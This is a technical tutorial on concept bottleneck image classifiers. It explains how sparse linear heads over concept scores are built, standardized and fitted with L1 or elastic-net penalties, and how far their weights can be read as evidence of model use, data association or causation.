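# Sparse linear classifiers over concept scores: fitting them and reading their weights

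## What a sparse linear head does and what its weights are asked to show

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) classifies an input, usually an image, in two stages. It first scores the input on each of a list of named concepts, such as "citrus fruit" or "a yellow color", and then computes the class from those scores alone. The second stage is usually a linear layer, called the linear head, in which every class has one weight per concept and the class score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Builders often force most of the weights to exactly zero, which makes the head sparse. A person can then list the few concepts that enter the score for "lemon" and see how heavily each one counts, which is much of the reason for building a CBM.

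Someone who finds a weight of 0.8 on "a yellow color" for the class "lemon" may take it for a fact about the fitted model, about photographs of lemons, or about lemons themselves. One of these readings can be true while another is false.

### From image to class score

The first stage begins with a backbone, a pretrained network that turns the image into d numbers, called features. ResNet-50, a common image network, produces 2,048 unnamed features. A concept layer then maps the features to concept scores, one per named concept. If this layer is linear, its weights form a matrix, W_c. Depending on the model, a concept score may be a probability, a logit (the unbounded number that a squashing function turns into a probability) or a similarity between the image and a piece of text.

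That last kind of score usually comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). One network turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector. Training raises the cosine of the angle between the two vectors when the image and text belong together and lowers it when they do not. After training, the cosine between the vectors for a photograph and the phrase "citrus fruit", a number between −1 and 1, is a rough measure of how well the phrase fits the photograph. A label-free bottleneck is a CBM that gets its scores from such a model and its list of concepts from a language model, so no one has to label the concepts in each image by hand.

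Raw scores for different concepts have different scales, so builders standardize each concept's scores by subtracting their mean over the training images and dividing by their standard deviation. A standardized score of 2 is then two standard deviations above the mean, and a negative score is below the mean.

Write $s_k(x)$ for the score of concept $k$ on image $x$, $w_{ck}$ for that concept's weight for class $c$ (an entry of the head's weight matrix, W_F) and $b_c$ for the class's bias, a constant. The head computes

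$$z_c(x) = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\, s_k(x)$$

and a softmax turns the class scores into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Each product $w_{ck}\, s_k(x)$ is the contribution of concept $k$ to class $c$ on that image. Suppose a head has three concepts and two classes, and a photograph of an orange comes in:

| Concept | Score | Weight for orange | Contribution to orange | Weight for lemon | Contribution to lemon |
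|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| citrus fruit | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| an orange color | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| a yellow color | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| (bias) | | | 0.1 | | 0.2 |
| Class score | | | 2.5 | | 0.8 |

The softmax depends only on the gap between the class scores, here 1.7, and gives "orange" a probability of about 85%. "Citrus fruit" has a large weight for both classes but adds only 0.2 to the gap. The two colors add 1.6, and the biases subtract 0.1. If "tennis ball" were a third class, the citrus score could affect the prediction much more.

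The toy example follows a real case from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, in which Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) plotted their model's weights for "orange" and "lemon". The model strongly linked "citrus fruit" to both classes, orange colors to "orange", and yellow colors and limes to "lemon". The largest weights in their models usually lie between 0.5 and 1.

### Where the design came from

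*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the bottleneck its name and modern form. Systems for recognizing faces and animals already worked this way in 2009, before neural networks that went straight from pixels to labels overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues wrote the model as f(g(x)), where g produces the concept scores and f the prediction, and tried it on two tasks. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays through ten clinical variables such as bone spurs, and the other identified bird species through 112 attributes such as wing color. Only the bird model had a linear head; for the X-rays, f was a small three-layer network. Koh and colleagues were most interested in intervention. For example, a radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can overwrite that one score, and the grade changes accordingly. To train these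 models, people had to label the concepts in the training data.

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the features of ordinary pretrained networks and refitted only the last layer, with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. On a standard set of 1,000 object classes, about 20 features per class classified images nearly as accurately as all 2,048. Because the features were not named concepts, a reader still had to guess from visualizations what each one responded to.

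Oikarinen and colleagues combined the two lines of work by putting a layer of named concepts under a sparse head, and later work still uses this design. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts its concepts from the backbone itself, but keeps the frozen backbone, the concept layer and the sparse linear head on standardized scores. In its model, the classes "modem" and "radio" share concepts related to ports, switches and antennas, while indicator lights favor "modem" and control knobs favor "radio".

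The same few image collections recur throughout this work. The last column below gives the number of concepts in one published bottleneck for each collection. The skin lesion count comes from De Santis and colleagues, and the others come from Oikarinen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small, low-resolution photographs of everyday things | 10 | 50,000 | 128 |
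| CIFAR-100 | the same, with finer classes | 100 | 50,000 | 824 |
| CUB | bird species | 200 | about 6,000 | 211 |
| Places365 | scenes, such as mountains or ice cream parlors | 365 | 1–2 million | 2,202 |
| ImageNet | objects and animals of all kinds | 1,000 | about 1.3 million | 4,505 |
| ISIC2018 | pigmented skin lesions | 7 | about 10,000 | 73 |

### Why a dense head is hard to read

With 4,505 concepts and 1,000 classes, the ImageNet head has about 4.5 million weights. Nearly all of them are nonzero in a dense head, while the sparse head of Oikarinen and colleagues has 34,550 nonzero weights, or about 35 per class.

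A dense linear head is hard to interpret partly because it has so many weights, but mostly because no short list of concepts accounts for its result. The five largest contributions typically make up a few percent of a decision in the dense version of a model, compared with 60–70% in the sparse version. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example in which a dense model labels a photograph of a toy poodle "miniature poodle" with 96% confidence. The ten largest contributions include "long, curly hair" and "a poodle", but also "a cygnet", "a marshmallow" and "a person in a lab coat", and almost the whole score comes from some 4,500 other concepts.

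Wong and colleagues tested whether the most heavily weighted features in a dense last layer can substitute for the full set. They used a classifier that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative. When it could use only its top five features, its accuracy fell from 92% to 53%, close to chance. When they removed only those five, accuracy was still 91%, so the dense layer's "most important" features were neither sufficient nor necessary. With a sparse layer, the top five features alone gave the full 90% accuracy, and the remaining features gave 51%.

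They also showed annotators visualizations of five features that a model used for an undisclosed class, along with their weights, and asked which of three images the model would score highest for that class. Annotators chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing.

Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers the names of the top five concepts behind a prediction and asked which of two explanations was more reasonable. Sparse and dense heads did about equally well. The researchers suggest this is probably because the two heads often have similar top concepts, and the workers could not see how much of the decision those five covered. A list of names can look sensible while leaving out nearly everything that produced the score, so ratings of this kind are weak evidence that an explanation is complete.

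### Three meanings of "matters"

Someone who asks "Which concepts matter for this class?" may want to know about use, association, or definition and cause. Use means which scores enter the fitted model's sum, and how heavily. Association means which concepts go with the class in the data, whether or not this model uses them. Definition and cause concern which concepts make something a member of the class, or bring the class about.

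It is easy to confuse the features a model uses to predict a class with those that appear alongside the class in the data or those that define it. For the ImageNet class "quill", the sparse layer of Wong and colleagues used features that, judging by the visualizations, included a feather-like texture and a glass bottle in the background. Bottles presumably appear beside quills in ImageNet photographs, but an object can be a quill without a bottle nearby.

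The concept lists also make the weights easy to misread. Oikarinen and colleagues collected candidates by asking a language model for the most important features for recognizing each class, things commonly seen around it, and broader categories that contain it. All three kinds of concept go into one vocabulary, and a concept's weight does not indicate which kind it is.

The weights are good evidence of how the classifier uses each concept, because the class score is just a weighted sum of the concept scores. Raising a weight by 0.1 changes the class score on an image by exactly 0.1 times the concept score. Oikarinen and colleagues used this to correct mistakes. Their model had labelled a hamper "shopping basket", so they raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for "hamper" and lowered it for "shopping basket". Five such edits, which changed ten weights in all, corrected 38 predictions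 on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong.

Two scores are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together across images (the usual measure runs from −1 to 1). A sparse head may give weight to one of two correlated concepts and none to the other, so a concept with no weight may still be associated with the class. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give an example from outside image classification. They fitted a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. An attribution true to the model gives body mass index no credit, while one true to the data gives it some because it is correlated with features in the model. For a linear model, the attribution true to the model is the weight times the feature's value minus its mean. Standardized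 scores have a mean of zero, so this equals the contribution in the orange-and-lemon table. Chen and colleagues regard neither kind of attribution as right in general. A rejected loan applicant needs one that is true to the bank's model, whereas a biologist looking for genes behind a drug response needs one that is true to the data.

Whether a concept's weight is zero or nonzero does not show whether the concept is related to the class. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) imagine a disease that is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model must correct for age by giving it a weight. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues doubt that the model "uses" age in the ordinary sense, since the weight may remove the effect of age from the output. Their doubt is fair,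 and "use" is best taken to mean only that the score enters the sum. They agree that sparsity leaves fewer features to investigate, but deny that it makes a model interpretable without knowledge of how its data arose.

A concept's weight does not show whether the concept causes the outcome. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough". Both concepts may be useful for prediction, but a reader who took them for causes might conclude that suppressing a cough lowers the risk of cancer. Koh and colleagues had already made this distinction for their interventions, which change the model's score for a concept without changing the patient's condition. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the swelling score can still improve the prediction.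 The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls confusing attribution with causal effect a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

At most, a weight is direct evidence of how the head uses a score, not of how it uses the concept the score is named after. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrongly detects a necktie in a celebrity's photograph and then relies on that score to decide between "male" and "female". The weight correctly shows that the model relies on the score labelled "necktie". Whether the model relies on neckties depends on the concept layer and can't be read from the head's weights. Scores can also carry information about the class that their names don't mention, which researchers call leakage.

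## Producing concept scores without labels and preparing them

When people have labelled the concepts in every training image, the labels determine what each score should be. A label-free bottleneck needs a substitute, and the usual starting point is the pipeline of Oikarinen and colleagues.

### From class names to a concept layer

The pipeline starts with only the class names. For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for features, surroundings and broader categories. They included two worked examples in each prompt and ran every prompt twice to reduce the effect of randomness. For "scuba diver", the answers included "a wet suit" and "flippers". For the birds of CUB, they asked only for features, so they got just 211 concepts for 200 species.

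The pooled answers are noisy, and five filters clean them up. The table follows one CIFAR-10 run through all five.

| Filter | Drops a concept if | Examples | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (raw list) | | | 177 |
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Too close to a class name | text similarity is above 0.85 | "cars", "vehicle", "a plane" | 164 |
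| Too close to another concept | text similarity is above 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Missing from the images | its five highest CLIP similarities average below 0.25 | "a mechanic", "several seats inside" | 147 |
| Poorly learned | its score agrees with CLIP's at less than 0.45 | "a bed", "a coffee mug" | 142 |

Text similarity here combines the cosines from CLIP's text encoder and from a general sentence encoder. Only the fourth cutoff changes between datasets. It is 0.25 for both CIFAR datasets, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet. The CIFAR cutoff is lower because CLIP responds weakly to CIFAR's tiny images. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the cutoffs mainly by trial and error. The run in the table started from a new set of GPT-3 answers, so its final list differs from the 128 concepts in their main CIFAR-10 model.

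The fifth filter has to wait until the concept layer exists. To train that layer, Oikarinen and colleagues first compute CLIP's similarity between every training image $x_i$ and every concept phrase $t_k$, and store the results in a matrix $P$ with one row per image and one column per concept. The concept layer's matrix, W_c, starts out random. Write $q_k$ for the list of scores that the layer gives concept $k$ over all training images, and $p_k$ for the matching column of $P$. Training adjusts W_c to maximize, summed over the concepts,

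$$\text{sim}(t_k, q_k) = \frac{\bar q_k^{\,3} \cdot \bar p_k^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_k^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar p_k^{\,3} \rVert}$$

where the bar marks a standardized list and the cube applies to each entry separately. The result lies between −1 and 1. After training, the backbone and W_c produce the scores on their own, without CLIP.

This would be the ordinary correlation between the two lists if the scores weren't cubed. Cubing makes the images that score far from average dominate the result. An image three standard deviations above the mean in both lists adds 9 to the plain product and 729 to the cubed one, while an image one standard deviation above adds 1 to either. *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* (2026) uses the same function because a concept such as "striped" is present in only a few images, and the plain cosine loses those few in the noise from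 the rest.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the cubed cosine on the output units of a ResNet-50, where each unit's class is known. It matched 63% of the units to the correct class name, averaged over four image collections, compared with 10% for the plain cosine. Another measure reached 77%, but it is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot train a layer with it.

The objective does not fix the scale of the scores, because it standardizes $q_k$ before comparing. Doubling a row of W_c doubles every score for that concept but leaves the similarity unchanged. The spread of a concept's raw scores is therefore arbitrary, which matters once a penalty acts on the weights.

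### What the filters change

Oikarinen and colleagues also trained models with one filter switched off at a time, and with none at all.

| Filters in use | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 86.26% | 142 | 71.89% | 4,380 |
| No length filter | 86.55% | 146 | 71.88% | 5,347 |
| No class-name filter | 86.74% | 148 | 71.93% | 4,671 |
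| No duplicate filter | 86.42% | 151 | 70.90% | 6,515 |
| No presence filter | 86.41% | 147 | 71.92% | 4,478 |
| No fit filter | 86.33% | 147 | 71.88% | 4,462 |
| None | 86.56% | 177 | – | 9,087 |

Accuracy hardly changes. The one visible drop is on ImageNet without the duplicate filter, where the researchers could not make the head as sparse as the others. They suspect the solver did not work well with so many concepts. They ran out of memory when they used all 9,087 concepts.

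Removing the filters raises CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.3 points but changes the weights much more. With the filters on, the largest weights for the class "automobile" go to four wheels and a steering wheel. Without them, the three largest go to "cars", "car" and "a car", which only restate the class name. "A bed" also gets a small positive weight, although CIFAR-10 has no beds.

Accuracy can reveal that a concept list lacks what the task needs, but it can't certify the list. When Oikarinen and colleagues switched to ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, for their candidate concepts, accuracy on CUB fell from 74.31% to 2.19%, because ConceptNet contains nothing useful about birds like the groove-billed ani. On the other four datasets, accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 1.5 points. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) argues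 more generally that task accuracy is weak evidence that scores measure the concepts they are named after, since even random concepts can produce good accuracy.

How strictly to screen out class names is a judgment call. De Santis and colleagues instruct the language model not to use them and ask again if it does. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, go much further. For "tiger shark", they remove "tiger", "shark", "fish", "animal", other species of the same kind and any synonyms. The label-free pipeline drops a broader category only if its wording is too close to a class name. A large weight on "fish" for a shark class may then show little more than that the backbone recognizes sharks.

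Cutoffs for duplicates don't transfer between pipelines either. De Santis and colleagues merge concepts only when their similarity is above 0.98, but they use a different text encoder and put every phrase in the same template sentence, which probably raises all the similarities. Both filters compare wording, so two phrases with quite different wording can pass even if their scores rise and fall together across the images.

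### Other sources of scores

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat a concept as a direction in the backbone's feature space. They take 50 pairs of example images, fit a linear classifier that separates the images with the concept from those without it, and keep the vector $c_k$ perpendicular to the boundary. The score of an image with features $f(x)$ is

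$$s_k(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot c_k}{\lVert c_k \rVert^2}$$

The example images can come from another dataset, so the task's own images need no concept labels. When the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, no example images are needed, because CLIP's text embedding of a concept's name, such as "stripes", can serve as $c_k$. On CIFAR-100, 527 such text directions gave 60.0% accuracy and 170 directions learned from images gave 52.0%, compared with 70.1% for the original model. The two sets of directions cover different concepts, so the gap between them doesn't show that text directions are better.

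For specialist images, learning concepts from example images looks safer, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP unreliable on terms like "blue whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. Their classifier using eight clinical concepts learned from a separate dermatology dataset nearly matched the original skin-lesion model (an area under the ROC curve of 0.947 against 0.963, where 0.5 is chance). But a concept direction learned from borrowed images may not fit the task's images if the same concept looks different in the two sets, a problem Schmalwasser and colleagues analyze.

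The simplest option is to use CLIP's similarities as they are. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) does this with 50 GPT-3 phrases per class, or 50,000 for ImageNet, and trains no concept layer. It passes the head's weights through a softmax, so every weight is positive and none is exactly zero.

CLIP returns a score for any phrase, even one that describes nothing visible. In Yang and colleagues' model, one of the three most heavily weighted concepts for the Barberton daisy is that the flower is named after the city of Barberton. Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a concept and asked them to select the ones the phrase described. Averaged over 11 datasets, annotators selected 14% of the images for phrases chosen by the model's selection method and 22.5% for phrases chosen at random from the candidates. The selection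 method favors specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match, and CIFAR's blurry images also lowered the figures.

The scores of Oikarinen and colleagues did better on a looser test, in which crowd workers judged the ten highest-scoring images for each of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts as a set instead of picking images one by one. In 76% of ratings, the workers agreed that the concept's name matched the images. Neither study checked the scores of lower-ranked images.

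All these CLIP-based scores inherit CLIP's mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues note that random errors can cancel out over many images, but the concept layer learns consistent ones, such as always assigning "sky" and "clouds" together. Sammani and colleagues point to CLIP's tendency to respond to words written in an image, which a concept layer trained on CLIP's scores can transfer to a backbone that lacked it.

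A different idea is to ask which few concepts together rebuild the image's vector. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, assemble a vocabulary of 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases from image captions. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, so they first subtract the mean of each kind. For a centered image vector $z$ and a matrix $C$ of concept vectors, they then solve

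$$\min_{s \ge 0} \; \lVert C s - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert s \rVert_1$$

and the entries of $s$ are the concept scores, of which 5 to 20 are typically nonzero. They rule out negative scores because most concepts, "tiger" for example, have no meaningful opposite.

In SpLiCE, each concept's score depends on the other concepts in the vocabulary. For example, SpLiCE describes curly-coated retrievers mainly as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". If those three concepts account for the image, "curly hair" can get a score of zero even though the dog has curly hair.

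*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) builds a classifier on this idea. It extracts candidate concepts from CLIP's image encoder, uses multimodal and language models to name and rate them, and chooses a subset that reconstructs the image vectors well. It scores each image with orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the concept that best explains the remainder of the image vector until it has selected a set number of concepts. With a small CLIP backbone, accuracy averaged 76.9% over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, compared with 77.0% for a linear classifier on the raw features and 71.3% for the label-free pipeline. In the paper's ablation, these scores also performed better than plain CLIP similarities.

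In this design, the concept scores are sparse and the weight matrix is dense. Gong and colleagues fit the classifier to the rebuilt image vector, so a concept's weight for a class is the dot product of the concept's text vector with a class vector. Two concepts with similar text vectors must therefore get similar weights, even if weights fitted separately for each concept would differ.

De Santis and colleagues also take concepts from the backbone, but train a separate layer to score them. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the backbone's features from a layer in which only a few units are active at once. GPT-4.1 names each unit from ten images that activate it and ten that don't. Because the name may not describe the unit accurately, GPT-4.1 then marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, and the new concept layer learns from those annotations.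 Naming and marking cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts of the ImageNet model. On held-out images, the new layer matched GPT-4.1's annotations well (an average area under the ROC curve of 0.89 on ImageNet). This shows that the concepts are learnable, but not that GPT-4.1 marked them correctly.

### Spread and the L1 penalty

Raw scores differ in spread for reasons that have little to do with what the concepts mean. In the label-free pipeline, the objective does not fix the scale of the scores. In the formula of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, doubling the length of a concept vector halves its scores. These differences matter under an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the head's absolute weights to the loss. The penalty favors concepts whose scores have a larger spread, because they need smaller weights to have the same effect on the output.

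Suppose the raw similarities for "a yellow color" have a standard deviation of 0.04 over the training images, and the raw similarities for "a pitted rind" have a standard deviation of 0.01. The yellow concept then needs a weight of 12.5 for a rise of one standard deviation to add 0.5 to the score for "lemon", while the rind concept needs a weight of 50. The penalty is therefore four times as large for the rind concept, even though the effect on the score is the same.

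This can reverse which concept gets into the model. A weight leaves zero only if doing so lowers the average loss by more than λ per unit of weight. Suppose the rind is the more useful of the two:

| Concept | Standard deviation | Fall in loss per unit of weight, standardized score | Fall in loss per unit of weight, raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow color | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| a pitted rind | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

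The last column is the product of the two before it. On raw scores with λ = 0.008, yellow color gets a nonzero weight and rind texture gets zero. Standardizing the scores and setting λ = 0.4 reverses this. Someone reading the first model would conclude that rind texture does not matter for lemons, but the spread of the scores determined which concept got a nonzero weight.

Standardized scores avoid this, and the solver that De Santis and colleagues use to fit the head assumes standardized inputs. The means and standard deviations computed on the training set have to stay fixed afterwards. But standardizing also gives a concept that CLIP barely responds to the same spread as the others, and much of that spread may be noise. The presence filter removes some of these concepts beforehand.

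*CHOQOLATE* (2026) instead rescales each concept's CLIP similarities so that the lowest training score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A single unusual image can then set either end of the scale, and the spread of scores within that range still differs between concepts.

### Logits, probabilities and yes/no values

A weight on a yes/no value is the easiest to read because it is the amount that the concept's presence adds to the class score. A weight on a probability works similarly but adds less when the concept is uncertain, and a weight of 0.8 adds at most 0.8. Logits are unbounded, so a concept's contribution can keep growing even when the concept is already almost certain to be present. For example, a rise in the logit from 3 to 6 moves the probability only from 95% to 99.8% but doubles the contribution.

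A larger logit may not reflect a better match. A linear concept score without a constant term is the product of the length of the feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them, and only the cosine measures how well the two line up. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) attributes 99.7% of the variance of the scores in a standard CBM to the two lengths and 0.3% to the cosine. Standardizing each concept's scores removes the effect of its weight vector's length, which scales them all equally, but not the effect of the length of each image's feature vector.

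After standardization, a concept score of zero is the average over the training images. Oikarinen and colleagues corrected a "poke bonnet" prediction to "strainer" by changing the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, which strictly means that the image is about as hat-like as average. An average score is close to saying the concept is absent if the concept is rare, but not if it is common. Their charts also print "NOT" before any concept with a negative score, even one just below average.

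A standardized weight also has a larger effect when a rare concept appears than when a common one does. For example, a yes/no concept present in half the training images has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one present in 1% of them has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Going from absent to present is therefore a step of 2 standard deviations for the first and about 10 for the second. If both weights are 0.5, that step adds 1 to the class score for the common concept and about 5 for the rare one. Dividing a standardized weight by the concept's standard deviation gives its effect per unit of the original score.

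## Fitting the head with L1 and elastic-net penalties

Once the scores are standardized, the remaining job is to choose the head's weights and biases. Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to an image's true class. It is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit for a confident wrong one. Minimizing it alone gives a dense head, so builders add a cost on the weights. With $y_i$ for the true class of image $x_i$ and $N$ for the number of training images, the elastic-net objective is

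$$\min_{W_F,\, b} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid x_i) \; + \; \lambda \left[ \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \sum_{c,k} w_{ck}^2 + \alpha \sum_{c,k} |w_{ck}| \right]$$

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, is the L1 share. The penalty uses only the absolute values of the weights when α = 1, which gives the lasso, and only their squares when α = 0, which gives ridge regression. The factor of ½ cancels the 2 from differentiating a square. The penalty does not include the biases.

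Published versions of the formula differ, so a value of λ copied from one may not suit another. De Santis and colleagues average the loss over the images, as above, while Oikarinen and colleagues write it as a sum. The sum is N times as large as the average, so the same sparsity needs a λ N times as large, or 50,000 times on CIFAR-10. Oikarinen and colleagues also leave the norm of the weights unsquared. This is probably a slip, because their solver applies the squared penalty.

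### Why L1 produces exact zeros

As a positive weight shrinks toward zero with the others fixed, the L1 part of the penalty falls at a constant rate of λα per unit of weight. This term has a corner at zero, where moving the weight in either direction raises the term by λα per unit. The weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it lowers the loss by more than λα per unit.

The squared part of the penalty has a slope of λ(1 − α)w, which approaches zero as w does. A small enough step away from zero therefore reduces the loss by more than it increases the squared penalty, however weak the concept is. This is why ridge regression makes the weights of weak concepts small but almost never zero.

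A simplified case shows the sizes involved. Suppose the head predicts one numerical target under squared loss instead of cross-entropy, and the standardized scores are uncorrelated with one another. Let $b_k$ be the average product of concept k's score and the target. This is the concept's marginal effect, and it equals the weight that the concept would get without a penalty. Because the scores are uncorrelated, the objective splits into a separate problem for each weight:

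$$\min_{w_k} \; \tfrac{1}{2}(w_k - b_k)^2 + \lambda\left[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\, w_k^2 + \alpha |w_k|\right]$$

Its solution, which *Descriptor Selection via Log-Sum Regularization for the Biological Activities of Chemical Structure* uses to choose among molecular properties, is

$$w_k = \frac{S(b_k, \lambda\alpha)}{1 + \lambda(1-\alpha)}, \qquad S(b, t) = \text{sign}(b)\,\max(|b| - t,\, 0)$$

S is the soft-thresholding operator, which moves a number toward zero by t and stops at zero. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.99, t is 0.099 and the divisor is 1.001, so an effect of 0.60 gives a weight of (0.60 − 0.099) / 1.001, or about 0.50. The table compares this setting with others at the same λ.

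| Concept | Marginal effect | α = 0 (ridge) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.99 | α = 1 (lasso) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow color | 0.60 | 0.545 | 0.524 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| an oval shape | 0.25 | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| a glossy surface | 0.08 | 0.073 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge regression shrinks all three weights by the same 9% and sets none to zero. At α = 0.99, the weight for "glossy surface" becomes zero even though the concept affects the target, because its effect is smaller than the threshold.

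### Shrinkage and refitting

The penalty also shrinks the weights of the concepts that remain. At α = 0.99, both weights are about 0.10 smaller than the corresponding effects, a reduction of a sixth for yellow color but two-fifths for oval shape. The effect of yellow color is 2.4 times that of oval shape, but its weight is 3.3 times as large. An L1 penalty thus exaggerates the lead of the strongest concepts, even in this ideal case with no correlation. Under cross-entropy there is no such simple formula, but the weights shrink in the same way.

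The usual remedy is to fit twice. The first fit uses the penalty to select concepts. The second estimates the weights of the selected concepts without the penalty and keeps all other weights at zero. In the example, refitting restores the weights to 0.60 and 0.25. A milder version, the relaxed lasso, takes a weighted average of the two fits. Weighting them equally gives about 0.55 and 0.20.

Whether refitting improves predictions depends on how strong the signal is. Shrinkage biases the weights toward zero but also makes them vary less from one training sample to another. According to *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025), shrinkage helps when the signal is weak and hurts when it is strong, because the penalty then shrinks large coefficients too much. Refitting increases the risk of fitting noise. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection,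 and the Lasso* (2017) measures this by degrees of freedom, roughly how closely a fit can follow its training data. The relaxed lasso has more degrees of freedom than the lasso but fewer than methods that search directly for the best subset of variables.

*Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) also points out that refitting keeps the lasso's mistakes about which variables belong in the model. For example, if the penalty has dropped the "glossy surface" concept, the refit will not bring it back.

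An unpenalized refit of a softmax head can have no finite solution. If the surviving concepts separate a class perfectly in the training images, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow. Such separation could easily happen on CUB, which has only about 30 training images per species, because a typical label-free head has about 30 concepts per class. A small squared penalty in the refit keeps the weights finite.

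The R package glmnet can do this kind of refit. GLM-SAGA, the solver that most CBM builders use, can also end its run with an unpenalized fit, which is easy to mistake for this refit, but that fit includes every concept and is therefore dense. Oikarinen et al. and De Santis et al. do not refit, so the weights in their charts are shrunken.

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, recover accuracy by freezing the sparse head and continuing to train the network beneath it, so that the features adapt to the few remaining weights. On CUB, with about five features per class, this raised accuracy from 81.8% to 85.3%, compared with 86.6% for the dense model. Their features are unnamed, but in a CBM the same step could change what the concept scores measure while their names stayed the same.

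### How GLM-SAGA fits the head

Before 2021, the standard tool was glmnet, which grew out of *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010). Coordinate descent adjusts one weight at a time, cycling through them all until they converge. This works well for small problems but is hard to parallelize on a GPU. Wong and colleagues wrote GLM-SAGA to fit sparse layers on ImageNet, and researchers building CBMs later adopted it.

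The solver works on small batches of images. For one image and one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights is the list of concept scores multiplied by a single number, the residual. The residual is the predicted probability of the class minus 1 if the image belongs to it, or minus 0 if it doesn't. GLM-SAGA keeps a table of the latest residuals for every training image and repeats these steps:

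1. Compute new residuals for the images in the batch, and from them the batch's average gradient, $g_{\text{new}}$.
2. Compute the average gradient of the same images from the residuals in the table, $g_{\text{old}}$.
3. Move the weights by a learning rate η, using $\bar g$, the average of the stored gradients over all training images: $W_F \leftarrow W_F - \eta\,(g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}} + \bar g)$. Move the biases in the same way.
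4. Soft-threshold every weight by ηλα and divide it by 1 + ηλ(1 − α). Leave the biases alone.
5. Put the new residuals in the table and update $\bar g$.

The correction in step 3 removes most of the noise from using a small batch. Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.02 over the whole training set but 0.11 on one batch. If the same images gave 0.10 earlier and the stored average over all images is 0.01, the corrected gradient is 0.11 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.02. As the weights settle, new and old gradients for the same images become nearly equal, and the noise approaches zero. This variance reduction, as statisticians call it, matters for sparsity because a noisy gradient would keep pushing weak weights back and forth across the threshold.

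The thresholding in step 4 is small but happens after every batch. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.99, it moves each weight toward zero by up to 0.0099. A weight of 0.007 after the gradient step becomes exactly zero, and one of 0.300 becomes 0.290. A weight stops changing when the gradient step adds back what the thresholding removes.

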